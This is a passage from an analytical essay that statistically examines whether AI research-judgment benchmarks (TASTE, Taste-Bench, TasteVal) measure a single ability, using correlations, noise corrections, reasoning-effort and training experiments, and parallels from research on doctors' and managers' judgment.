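| Neither | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.66, 0.30 | 0.48 |

Without this one model, the research correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.36 and the engineering correlation roughly doubles. With only the other ten models, engineering would have looked like the better-supported trait. This instability isn't surprising, because with 11 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.70 is about 0.18 to 0.92.

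The averages hardly change, and they are nearly the same in all three rows. Two scores on the same subject agree no better than two scores that share only the benchmark, as we would expect if all four scores measured a single ability. In that case, multiplying the correlations of two separate pairs should also give the same product however the four scores are paired. The three products are 0.22, 0.19 and 0.20 without Mistral, and 0.27, 0.18 and 0.13 with it. The second set matches less well, but chance could easily produce differences that large with so few models.

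The single ability may not be research judgment, though. General capability or skill at reading long transcripts would produce the same pattern. Both methods also ask a model to pick one of two written options after reading a transcript, so any talent for that format raises all four scores. A more demanding test would compare fork questions with complete research runs and include a trait that should differ from research judgment, such as writing correct code.

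Including the three excluded models, for a total of 14, raises the correlation between the two research scores from 0.70 to 0.87. Most of the increase comes from Grok 4.20 Reasoning, which gave no readable answer in 459 of 1,004 attempts and scored below 10% on both kinds of research question. A model that often fails to answer in the required form will do badly on both kinds, whatever its judgment, so these failures can raise the correlation.

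### How noise lowers a correlation

The standard formula for how far noise weakens a correlation, known as attenuation, is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two scores. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.90, and the tests of them have reliabilities of 0.76 and 0.40. The expected correlation between the scores is then

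$$0.90 \times \sqrt{0.76 \times 0.40} \approx 0.50$$

Pan and colleagues don't report reliabilities, but the spread of the scores gives a rough idea of them. The parallel research score uses 48 questions, and the 11 models average 55% on it. If a model had a 55% chance of getting each question right, its score would have a standard deviation of about 7.2 percentage points across different sets of 48 questions. The models' actual scores have a standard deviation of only 6.1 points, and five of the 11 are identical. These questions therefore provide little evidence that the models differ at all.

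This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of luck on the differences between models, because they all answered the same questions and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the others. One minus the ratio of chance variance to observed variance is therefore a conservative estimate of reliability. It is 0.77 for parallel engineering, 0.78 for detour engineering and 0.75 for detour research. For parallel research it is below zero, so reliability there is probably low.

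Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula estimates the true one. For engineering, this raises the correlation from 0.26 to 0.33. Without Mistral, which accounted for most of the spread, the reliability of parallel engineering drops to 0.45, and the same correction raises the correlation from 0.51 to 0.85. The two sets of engineering questions seem to measure mostly different things when Mistral is in the sample, but nearly the same thing when it is excluded. Correcting for noise doesn't fix a correlation's dependence on one model, and it increases both the estimate and its uncertainty.

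### Coding ability

Pan and colleagues compared the 11 models' average scores with their public results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. The correlation is 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.89. They interpret this as evidence that their benchmark measures more than a model's ability to finish tasks. Some models' ranks support this interpretation. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks fifth on SWE-bench Verified but tenth on the fork questions, while GPT-5.5 ranks eighth on SWE-bench Verified and second on the fork questions. The top four models on SWE-bench Verified score within 4.0 points of each other on that test, but their Taste-Bench scores span 10.7 points.

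The interval is too wide to show whether the scores agree, because it includes both a negligible correlation and a very strong one. Noise in either score also lowers the correlation, and so do differences in testing conditions, such as the different amounts of reasoning some models used on the two benchmarks.

The separate figures for the two subjects fit the idea of a research trait less well. Scores on the engineering questions correlate with SWE-bench Verified at only 0.37 (95% CI −0.30 to 0.79), even though the questions come from a closely related set of coding tasks. The paper gives no correlation for the research questions, but the headline average is the simple mean of the engineering and research scores, so the research correlation can be calculated from the other two correlations and the spread of the scores. It is about 0.71.

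Scores on the research questions therefore correlate more strongly with a coding test (0.71) than scores on the engineering questions do (0.37), and about as strongly as the two research scores correlate with each other. Discriminant validity requires research scores to correlate less with the coding test than engineering scores do, and less than they correlate with each other. With only 11 models, the difference between 0.71 and 0.37 could easily be chance, so it doesn't prove that the research questions measure coding ability. But this pattern does make the moderate overall correlation of 0.63 poor evidence that they measure something else.

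### General capability and release dates

The link with general capability is much stronger in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index for 17 models that were at the frontier when released. They don't report a correlation, but a straight line explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the multiplier, which implies a correlation of about 0.92. Two lines that meet at the December 2025 change in trend explain 95%.

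A model's release date alone predicts its compute multiplier about as accurately as its results on dozens of other benchmarks do. A single line fitted to the release dates explains 82% of the variation in the multiplier, a correlation of about 0.91, and two lines explain 96%.

Agreement between almost any two scores is hard to interpret because newer models tend to be better at many things at once. Developers train them with more computing power, more data and better methods, which tends to improve how well they write code, translate, recall facts and plan experiments. A translation test would probably correlate highly with TasteVal across models from 2023 to 2026, but that wouldn't show that translation is part of research judgment. The choice of models can add to the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn fit their trends only to models that were at the frontier on release. This suits a study of progress,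 but it excludes weak new models and so strengthens the correlation between release date and capability.

A partial correlation estimates how far two scores agree among models with the same value of some third quantity, such as release date:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If two tests each correlate with release date at 0.9 and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.85. After allowing for date, what remains is

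$$\frac{0.85 - 0.81}{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.21$$

The correlation between the tests has fallen from a strong 0.85 to a weak 0.21. The 0.21 is also uncertain, because it comes from a small difference between two large numbers. If the true correlation between the tests were 0.81 instead of the observed 0.85, the 0.21 would be due entirely to sampling error.

If better research judgment is partly a result of general capability, controlling for capability removes some of the judgment along with the confounding. A partial correlation near zero would show only that the two tests share nothing beyond what capability predicts, and one or both tests could still measure judgment.

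Unlike TasteVal, TASTE shows almost no correlation between accuracy and release date (0.02 across the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested). Noise in the scores may be part of the reason. The 19 models also came out within about nine months, which leaves less time for progress to show than TasteVal's three years.

### The same models on three benchmarks

The most direct check is to compare how the benchmarks rank the same models. Only two models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, appear in all three of TASTE, Taste-Bench and TasteVal. Eleven more appear in two of the three. Some near matches don't count because TasteVal used Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3, while TASTE used Fable 5 and GLM 5.2.

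| Model | TASTE (accuracy) | Taste-Bench (average) | TasteVal (compute multiplier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 51% | 55.5% | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 59.7% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 59.5% | 0.47 |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 54.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48% | 54.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 46% | 53.9% | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 52% | 51.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48% | 49.0% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | – | 0.45 |
| Opus 4.8 | 55% | – | 0.84 |
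| Opus 4.7 | 49% | – | 0.50 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | – | 0.40 |
| Opus 4.5 | 54% | – | 0.12 |

Opus 5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on TASTE and TasteVal but lower on Taste-Bench. The TASTE gap is about three pairs out of 92, and the models' confidence intervals on TasteVal overlap (0.69 to 2.33 for Opus 5, 0.31 to 1.09 for GPT-5.6 Sol). Even with larger gaps, two models would be weak evidence of whether the benchmarks agree, because any two benchmarks would rank them in the same order half the time by chance.

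TASTE shares seven models with Taste-Bench and seven with TasteVal. The rank correlation between TASTE scores and those from the other benchmark is 0.15 for Taste-Bench and 0.07 for TasteVal. With seven models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.79 to be distinguishable from zero, so these samples are too small to show whether the benchmarks rank models similarly.

Across five Opus models, each new version did better than the last on TasteVal, with scores rising from 0.12 to 1.29. Their TASTE scores, in the same order, are 54%, 45%, 49%, 55% and 51%. Anthropic's models became about ten times as efficient at running experiments, but they did not get measurably closer to the safety researchers' preferences.

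This could reflect two separate abilities, but noise in TASTE explains it about as well. If all 19 models had guessed on 92 independent pairs, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, and the actual standard deviation is 5.1. The wording of the prompt also affects scores a good deal. The models' scores when predicting a researcher's preferences correlate at 0.59 with their scores when giving their own judgment on the same pairs and labels. A new set of pairs would probably lower the correlation further.

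TasteVal's ranking looks steadier. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the compute multipliers as if each run had stopped early, and the rankings after 5 GPU hours and after the full 40 had a rank correlation of 0.94. The first 5 hours are part of the same run on the same tasks, so this isn't a true retest. But the models' multipliers span an 85-fold range, so these models are much easier to rank than models that all score near 50%.

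Nobody has measured the reliability of TASTE or TasteVal, but if we guess 0.3 for TASTE and 0.9 for TasteVal, two perfectly correlated abilities would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.52. A correlation of that size would usually go undetected in a sample of seven models. The low agreement is therefore weak evidence against a single ability.

Taste-Bench and TasteVal also rank models differently, which noise in TASTE can't explain, but they have only three models in common. Opus 5 comes last of the three on Taste-Bench and first on TasteVal. Part of this conflict comes from Taste-Bench's engineering questions. On its research questions alone, which are closer to TasteVal's subject, Opus 5 comes first, but by only one question over GPT-5.5 and two over GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5's reasoning setting also differed between the studies. Pan and colleagues ran it at the default and the two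 GPT models at a very high setting, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5 at the maximum.

A better comparison would run the same 20 models on all three benchmarks at matched settings, which would cost little compared with building the benchmarks. With 20 models, any rank correlation above about 0.45 would be distinguishable from zero. TASTE would also need more pairs, because adding models does not make each model's score more reliable.

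### Factor analysis

With more than a handful of scores, comparing them two at a time becomes unwieldy. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could account for all the correlations at once. With two factors, the equation for a single ability gains a second term:

$$x_k = \lambda_{k1} f_1 + \lambda_{k2} f_2 + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the factors, and the $\lambda$ values are called loadings. The analyst chooses how many factors to use, then finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. The analyst then names the factors by interpreting the loadings. For example, if all the coding tests load on one factor and all the reading tests on the other, the analyst might call them "coding" and "reading".

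Even random scores produce a first factor that looks important. To choose the number of factors, Truong and Koyejo recommend parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random data of the same size and keeps only the factors that explain more variation than the matching factors in the random data. In their demonstration, 300 simulated models answer ten verbal and ten quantitative questions, and the two underlying abilities correlate at 0.3. The analysis correctly finds two factors, so a single "reasoning" score would have mixed two abilities.

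Psychologists developed these methods for human abilities, and Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ilić and Gignac (2024) were early in applying them to language models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that applying them directly overlooks a large difference between models and people. A language model's number of parameters, together with the data and computing used to train it, predicts much of its performance. People have no comparable design variable. If the analysis leaves out size, the strongest factor it finds may simply reflect size, though researchers will be tempted to call it general intelligence.

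Kearns found such a factor in results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. A rival approach from computer science, which compresses the benchmark scores into a few components and uses them to predict other scores, had the same trouble, because its main component also tracked size. Kearns's alternative puts size into the model explicitly. In simplified form, with $s$ for a model's size,

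$$f = a + b\,s + u, \qquad x_k = \lambda_k f + \varepsilon_k$$

The capability $f$ depends partly on model size, while $u$ represents differences in capability between models of the same size and $\varepsilon_k$ represents error in each test. This version removed the dominant factor and, after accounting for complexity, fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the computer-science approach.

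A strong first factor across several tests of research judgment would be ambiguous until the analysis controlled for model size or something similar. The leading developers usually don't publish the size of their models, so researchers would have to control for an index of general capability instead. That control is less satisfactory because the index combines test scores, some of which may depend on judgment.

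Even with perfect data, a further ambiguity would remain, because different theories of ability can imply exactly the same correlations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives an example with four scores, two for each of two abilities. In one theory, the abilities are separate but related. In the other, a general ability affects all four scores, and a smaller specific ability affects each pair.

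Correlations between scores may not show whether research judgment is two related abilities or one ability with some specialised parts. Suppose that two scores come from fork questions and two from full research runs. If there are two abilities that correlate at 0.5, and each score has a loading of 0.8 on its own ability, then scores of the same type correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and scores of different types at 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32. If each score instead has a loading of 0.566 on a general ability and 0.566 on one specific to its type, then scores of different types correlate at 0.566², or about 0.32, and scores of the same type at 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. Because both theories predict the same correlations, testing more models would not show which is right.

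### A few dozen related models

In practice, few models are available to test, so correlations between scores are imprecise. If two scores have an observed correlation of 0.50 across 30 independent models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. Across 200 models, it runs from 0.39 to 0.60. A factor analysis of ten scores is fitted to 45 correlations, and with 30 models most of them would be about as uncertain as the one in the first example.

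The first principal component of the four Taste-Bench scores (closely related to a first factor) accounts for 66% of the variation across the 11 models and 61% without Mistral, so the evidence for one common dimension looks fairly stable. But removing Mistral raises the loading of detour engineering from 0.43 to 0.79 and lowers that of parallel research from 0.85 to 0.59. An analyst naming the component from its loadings would probably choose different names with and without Mistral.

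The models aren't independent either. OpenAI and Anthropic made 17 of the 20 models in TasteVal's main experiment, and nine of the 19 in TASTE are Claude models. Successive models from one company usually share much of their training data and methods, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated models would. A confidence interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

Scores can also correlate because of how companies train their models. If a company adds coding tasks and research tasks to its training in the same year, both scores will rise in its next model, even if the two skills are unrelated. Another company might add only the coding tasks, and the correlation would fall. A factor found in this year's models may therefore reflect how a few companies currently train them, and it could disappear when they change their methods.

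Testing more models is of limited help. Hundreds of small open models are available, but most can't run a research project for 40 GPU hours, and a test on which nearly all of them score zero can't measure how judgment varies. Among the models that can do the work, differences in score are often smaller than the noise in current benchmarks.

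## Whether the same change moves every score

Correlations across models are hard to interpret, partly because models differ in many ways. A researcher can avoid this problem by changing one thing about a single model, such as how long it reasons before answering, and comparing its scores before and after.

Suppose each score depends on research judgment $g$ and on a skill $m_k$ that helps only with that test. Apart from noise, a change to the model then moves the score by

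$$\Delta x_k = \lambda_k\,\Delta g + \mu_k\,\Delta m_k$$

A change that improves judgment should raise every score that depends on judgment, while a change that improves only the skill for one test should raise only that test's score. For example, an agent that learned to pick the longer of two written options might do better on a quiz about filtering web text, but this wouldn't help it lower the error on the nine languages.

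A rise in every score wouldn't prove that research judgment is one ability. Longer reasoning also helps with mathematics and coding, so it could raise several scores through general capability. A score that doesn't change is evidence against a single ability only if the test could have detected a change.

### Longer reasoning

Many models have a setting for how much they reason, and researchers have varied it on all three of the main benchmarks.

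On TASTE, Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. They also had models score each proposal alone, then counted the higher-scored proposal in each pair as the model's choice. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 46% to 58% in this format, and it was the only model to improve in both. The gain therefore probably reflects more than a better technique for comparing two texts side by side.

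Both formats use the same 92 pairs and labels, though, so they aren't independent tests. A 12-point gain is only 11 pairs. If the two settings led to different choices on 30 pairs, chance would produce net changes with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ pairs, and 11 would be about two standard errors. Baig and colleagues tried several settings on 16 models, so one change of that size wouldn't be very surprising. Some of the gain may also come from predicting people better, since the standard prompt has the model predict what one particular rater preferred. Extra reasoning generally helped less when models gave their own judgment instead.

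Pan and colleagues reran Taste-Bench with two models at three reasoning settings each. From the lowest setting to the highest, GPT-5.6 Sol's score changed by −0.2 points (95% CI −3.2 to 2.8) and that of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by +2.2 points (−1.6 to 6.0). Luna scored almost as well at its lowest setting, which turns reasoning off, as at its highest.

Luna's overall change was small, but its accuracy on research questions rose from 43.8% to 54.5%, a net gain of 12 questions out of 112. On software questions it had a net loss of one out of 390. The benchmark's headline average weights the two subjects equally, which would make Luna's gain about 5 points. The research gain could be luck, because it is the largest of four changes (two models on two subjects) and Sol shows nothing similar. But at about 11 points it is close to Fable 5's gain on TASTE, so it is too early to conclude that reasoning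 has no effect on these forks.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 on TasteVal at three settings. They also built a version called Super-Think that requires the model to keep working between experiments until it has written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment has finished.

| Opus 5.0 setting | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Experiments cancelled per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
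| Medium | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.35 |
| Max | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Super-Think | 2.11 | 1.29 | 3.40 |

Both outcome scores rise at every step, though the last step is the least certain. In a comparison on six tasks, Super-Think was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the max setting, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have helped. The table implies a ratio of 1.64, presumably because it doesn't use the same six tasks for both settings. Super-Think also cost 53% more in total.

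Opus 5.0 also behaved differently when it reasoned more, in the Super-Think runs. It often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and listed conditions for stopping it early. It cancelled far more experiments, though still fewer than the human experts, who cancelled 5.4 per run. It also searched the literature much more widely, so some of the gain may come from knowing more methods rather than choosing better among those it already knew.

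### Different models, missing information or noise

The simplest explanation for the mixed results is that the studies varied the reasoning of different models. Fable 5 improved on TASTE, but nobody varied its reasoning on the other two benchmarks. A few models allow a more direct comparison. Opus 5's compute multiplier roughly doubled between low and max reasoning on TasteVal, but when Baig and colleagues varied its reasoning on TASTE, it didn't improve in both formats. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't improve in both formats either, and its score on Taste-Bench hardly changed.

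Opus 5's results are what we would expect if running experiments efficiently and matching researchers' preferences were separate abilities. But a real improvement could easily not show up on TASTE. The standard error of a change, calculated as for Fable 5, is about 6 points, so a true gain of 5 points would often look like no gain or even a loss.

The amount of reasoning also differed greatly. The models in TASTE's main comparison typically wrote at most a few thousand tokens per answer, while Super-Think could require 200,000 tokens for each experiment. A model that reasons for longer on TasteVal can use the time to read papers and study the data, but on the other two benchmarks it can only go over the same text again.

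Pan and colleagues favour a related explanation, that the evidence needed to choose correctly often doesn't exist yet at the fork, so more reasoning can't supply it. Both models wrote the most reasoning on the questions where that evidence appeared latest, and also answered those questions worst.

This can't be the whole explanation, because extra reasoning didn't help on the 219 questions where the hints in the transcript were supposed to be enough. On those questions, Sol went from 53.9% to 52.5% and Luna from 44.3% to 43.4%. Either the models had already used what they could from the hints, or GPT-5.5, which had the answers when it sorted the questions, overrated the hints.

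A better test would run one model at the same settings on all three benchmarks. For Opus 5, only the Taste-Bench runs are missing, although TASTE would also need several hundred more pairs to detect a change of a few points. The test should also include a task where longer reasoning ought to matter less, such as a factual quiz, to check whether the judgment scores rise more than scores in general.

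### Showing models the raters' past decisions

Baig and colleagues also varied the information they gave the models. In one condition they provided the instructions given to the human raters, in another they provided examples of the raters' scores and comments on other proposals, and in a third they provided both. The table gives accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | Neither | Instructions | Examples | Both |
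|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 48% | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

The instructions alone raised Fable 5's score by 14 points, slightly more than the gain from longer reasoning. Because they described what raters should reward and overlook, this improvement could come from access to the marking scheme. The examples helped Terra and Kimi K3 but made Opus 5 worse. With only 92 pairs, some of these differences are noise.

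The models' written explanations suggest how they used the examples. In one, a model noted that a particular rater usually gave a 3, marked down projects that relied on synthetic data, and saved the rare 4 for concrete security measurements. It then predicted that this rater would prefer the proposal about real security incidents. Baig and colleagues saw such reasoning regularly and considered it a flawed shortcut, so they left the examples out of the benchmark's standard prompt.

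Learning what experienced people value is also a normal part of learning to do research, so the habit has some value. But a model that has learned one rater's dislike of synthetic data has no obvious advantage in choosing experiments for TasteVal. If Terra's 12-point gain from adding examples to the instructions came from better judgment, the same examples should improve its answers to Taste-Bench's research questions. Those answers should stay the same if the examples taught it only about these ten people.

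### Teams of agents

Kanke compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model. In a team, two copies read the paper and drafted experiments separately, a third criticised the drafts, and a fourth chose and revised the final five. On average, 2.00 of a single agent's five experiments were sound, valuable and new, compared with 2.67 of a team's. The difference is 0.71 (95% interval −0.10 to 1.52) if one failed attempt is counted as zero. The two smallest models gained the most from working in teams, about one extra experiment each, while Claude Opus 5.5 did as well alone as in a team. Opus 5.5's team was at a disadvantage, because on six of the seven papers the fourth copy ran out of space and had to answer again at a lower reasoning setting.

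The teams differed from single agents more in how they tested ideas than in which ideas they tested. They more often required the whole margin of error, not just the average result, to clear the threshold, and they gave lower probabilities of success. But they proposed obvious follow-ups about as often as single agents (93 experiments against 88). They also proposed somewhat more experiments that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious (69 against 57), but that difference is too small to conclude much from.

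This fits the idea that designing a test and choosing a question are separate skills. However, the critic's job was to check scientific validity and feasibility, so better designs were the most likely result. A critic told to reject anything most researchers would think of might have changed the questions instead. If it changed them without improving the designs, that would be stronger evidence for two separate skills.

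### Training a model on decision forks

Pan and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on their forks, using only the 390 software questions. They split the questions into two halves with no tasks in common, trained one copy of the model on each half, and tested each copy on the half it hadn't been trained on.

Training worked as follows:

1. A "teacher", which was the same model with the correct direction added to its prompt, wrote out its reasoning and chose an answer. It almost always chose correctly because it had been told which direction succeeded.
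2. A "student" saw only what an ordinary test-taker sees. Training adjusted the student so that, at each point in the teacher's text, it gave similar probabilities to the possible next words.
3. The student then reasoned about the training questions by itself, and a short second round of training corrected its final choices.

Copying the reasoning was meant to make memorisation less likely. Each label is only A or B, and a model can memorise a few hundred of them without learning why they are right.

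On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the student answered 47.9% of the questions correctly in both orders, compared with 30.0% for the original model. It got 104 questions right that the original had missed, and missed 34 that the original had got right, a far bigger difference than chance would produce. Some of the improvement could have come from answering more consistently or in the required form, because Taste-Bench penalises answers that change with the order. Pan and colleagues also combined the probabilities from both orders into a single choice, which mostly removes this problem. By that measure the original model was right on 207 of the 390 questions (53%) and the student on 287 (74%), so the student had learned something about which direction succeeds.

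The student may have learned something fairly narrow. The two halves share no tasks, but they share all 11 software projects, so the student could have picked up what each project's tests usually require. The same procedure also produced all the questions, and many pair an agent's first idea with the replacement that worked, so a student could gain from learning to distrust the more obvious option. After about two hours of training on one GPU, the student scored slightly higher on these questions than Claude Opus 5 (46.7%), which probably reflects the questions more than the two models' general judgment.

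Pan and colleagues don't report how the student did on the 112 research questions. Testing it on them would be useful and take little work. If training on software forks also improved its choices about experiments, familiarity with the 11 projects could not easily explain the improvement.

### From better choices to finished software

Pan and colleagues then tested whether the student's choices could help an agent finish a task. They wrote a note for each of the 98 known forks in 41 software tasks, describing the situation and giving one direction to avoid and one to take. An untrained copy of Qwen3.6-27B, working as a coding agent, received the notes before it started. Each task's notes came from a student that hadn't trained on that task.

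| Advice | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| The student's choices (right on 77 of 98 forks) | 33.7% |
| The correct choice at every fork | 39.0% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that a forced-choice score matters for outcomes. Most other evidence compares models that differ in many ways, but here the same agent did the work each time, and hidden tests measured whether it succeeded. The student and the coding agent also started as the same model, so the advice didn't come from a stronger one. The result also supports the benchmark's labels. If the labelled directions had succeeded only by luck, following them in a new run shouldn't have raised the number of completed tasks from 6 to 16 of 41.

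The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training, because no agent received advice from the untrained model. A rough calculation suggests that this matters. Correct advice was worth 24.4 points. If wrong notes had no effect and the benefit grew in proportion to the share of correct notes, the student's 79% accuracy on these forks would be worth

$$0.79 \times 24.4 \approx 19 \text{ points}$$

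which is almost exactly the gain that Pan and colleagues found. On the same assumptions, the untrained model's 53% would be worth 13 points, and training would have added only about 6, or two to three tasks out of 41. If wrong notes do harm, training deserves more of the credit.

Besides a recommended choice, the notes included a header with instructions to run tests and fix any failures before submitting, which could help by itself. Some of the options also revealed part of the solution. One was to replace a particular check that expected a message about one type of security hardware, and an agent might benefit from reading that even if the note didn't recommend it. Giving other agents the same header and both options without a recommendation would show how much the choice itself contributes.

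A more basic limit is that the forks came from earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, so somebody had already found where the attempts went wrong and described the alternatives. A research agent starting a new project has to notice the fork and think of the options itself. The selection also favours tasks where a single decision seemed to matter, so advice would probably help less on a random sample. All 41 are software tasks with tests that show whether the work is finished, which research projects usually lack.

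### Training a judge on citations

Tong and colleagues trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations, using about 720,000 pairs. Accuracy rose from 58.1% to 77.3% for their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 69.7% to 82.7% for the 30-billion-parameter one.

To test transfer between fields, the researchers trained separate copies of the models on computer science papers alone. The larger model improved by 9.3 points in computer science, 3.4 in mathematics and 6.5 in physics. These gains could reflect either a single ability or a sense of what is popular, as could the models' success at predicting reviews and online attention.

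Some of their other gains show how much a score can rise because a model has learned the format. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 5.3% to 61.9%. As on Taste-Bench, a model can score 50% just by picking the same item in both orders, so most of this 57-point gain could come from more consistent choices.

Tong and colleagues then used the trained 4-billion-parameter judge to train two other models to propose ideas. Each model read the title and abstract of a paper and wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and training rewarded each idea according to the share of comparisons it won. Three language models compared each model's ideas from before and after training and decided by majority vote which had more potential impact. The larger model's post-training ideas won 81.5% of the time, and the smaller model's won 76.5%.

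So the ideas did improve, but only as rated by other language models. Much of the improvement didn't depend on citation training. When Tong and colleagues used an untrained judge to provide the rewards, the larger model's ideas still won 73.0% of the time. Citation training therefore accounts for 8.5 of the 31.5 points above 50%, although its share was larger on newer papers, where the ideas won 83.0% of the time with it and 70.5% without it. Training on one language model's rewards may produce ideas that other models rate highly, whether or not the ideas would work.

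Tong and colleagues list as a limitation that nobody carried out any of the ideas. This matters because AI-written ideas lost their advantage in Si and colleagues' execution study once people had tried them.

The experiment also can't show that judging ideas and proposing them are one ability, because different models did the two jobs. The judge got better at predicting citations, and its verdicts were then used as a reward to train another model to propose ideas. A more direct test would have the judge propose ideas before and after its citation training, with no other training, and compare the two sets. If the later ideas were no better, learning to recognise promising papers would not have been enough to improve the judge's own ideas.

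## Whether human experts have one general judgment ability

Researchers studied whether good judgment is a general ability in people long before anyone tested AI models for it. Their subjects have included doctors, managers, forecasters and scientists. Some samples include thousands of people, while only a few dozen AI models are available for testing.

### Doctors and case specificity

Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, who published a book on medical problem solving in 1978, wanted to find the reasoning process that makes a doctor an expert, so that medical schools could teach it. In studies of this kind, doctors and students saw actors playing patients and thought aloud as they worked. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that both groups used the same process of forming one or a few hypotheses early, then gathering information to confirm or reject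 them, but that the experts had better hypotheses. Research from the same period also found that performance on one case didn't predict performance on another. Medical educators call this case specificity. *Clinical Reasoning* describes it as the field's most reproducible result, and reports little consistency even between cases with the same diagnosis.

This seems to rule out a general ability to diagnose. But a single case is a very short test, and two short tests can correlate weakly even if they measure the same thing. If single cases correlate at $\rho_1$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over $k$ cases:

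$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

Suppose that $\rho_1$ is 0.1 (an invented figure). Ten cases then have a reliability of only 0.53, and reaching 0.80, a common target for important exams, takes 36:

$$\frac{36 \times 0.1}{1 + 35 \times 0.1} = \frac{3.6}{4.5} = 0.80$$

Testing a doctor on 36 cases takes nine hours at 15 minutes per case. A correlation of 0.1 between cases is compatible with a general ability, but a handful of cases can't measure it. We also can't tell from the formula what that ability is. The average over 36 cases might mostly reflect how much medicine a doctor knows.

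*How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) later analyzed three Canadian exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. The exams asked one or more questions about each case, so inconsistency between cases could be separated from inconsistency between questions about the same case. Students' tendency to do better on some cases than on others had an average variance of 0.0195. Their tendency to do better on some questions than on others within a case had a variance of 0.1106, more than five times as much.

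So "case specificity" is a somewhat misleading name, because most of the inconsistency was between questions about the same patient. If students knew a lot about hearts and little about kidneys, their correct answers would cluster by case. The inconsistency could come from very narrow gaps in knowledge or from measurement error, and researchers can't distinguish the two when each student takes the exam only once. Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, point out that psychologists have built theories of clinical reasoning on what may be measurement error.

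Differences between students were the smallest source of variation, probably in part because the students had all nearly finished medical school. Including first-year students would have increased the differences and made diagnosis look more like a general ability, even if the original students had performed exactly the same.

### Managers and assessment centres

Many employers choose managers with an assessment centre, a set of job simulations such as role plays, group discussions and presentations. After each exercise, trained assessors rate the candidate on traits such as leadership and communication. If these traits are stable, a candidate should get similar leadership ratings in the role play and the presentation.

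In 1982, Sackett and Dreher analysed ratings from three assessment centres and found that they clustered by exercise rather than by the ability being rated. A candidate who got a high leadership rating in the role play tended to get a high communication rating there too, regardless of their ratings in the presentation. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the method (here, the exercise) mattered more than the trait. Critics replied that the three centres were unusual and the analysis unsuitable, but *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings* reports the same pattern in two new sets of data and in three studies by other researchers.

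Later studies used larger samples and better statistics. *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024) reviews four that separate the effects of traits, exercises and general performance. In one of them, with 698 candidates, traits directly accounted for at most 1.1% of the variation in ratings. Another, *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2022), studied 2,917 candidates and found that the reliability of ratings came from candidates' general performance and their performance in particular exercises. Dewberry considers it settled "beyond reasonable doubt" that assessment centers do not measure the traits they score, and wants employers to stop scoring them.

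Many specialists disagree. When Lance made a similar proposal in 2008, ten experts replied, and almost all rejected Lance's reading of the evidence. *Exercises and Dimensions are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (2011) takes a middle position. It reports a general factor, exercise factors and a few broad traits in four samples. The special issue that Jackson, Blair and Ingold introduced in *Assessment centers* (2024) includes both Dewberry's article and a proposal to measure a new trait, inclusive leadership.

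They also disagree about what the exercise clusters are. Someone who believes in the traits may treat the clusters as error, for example because an assessor who liked the role play gave it high marks for everything. Lance thought employers should score exercises rather than traits, since it is useful to know how well someone handles a particular situation. Another view is that traits are real but appear only in situations that call for them, so a candidate might lead well in a discussion but not in a presentation. Dewberry replies that the evidence for this view may be a side effect of how assessment centres collect ratings.

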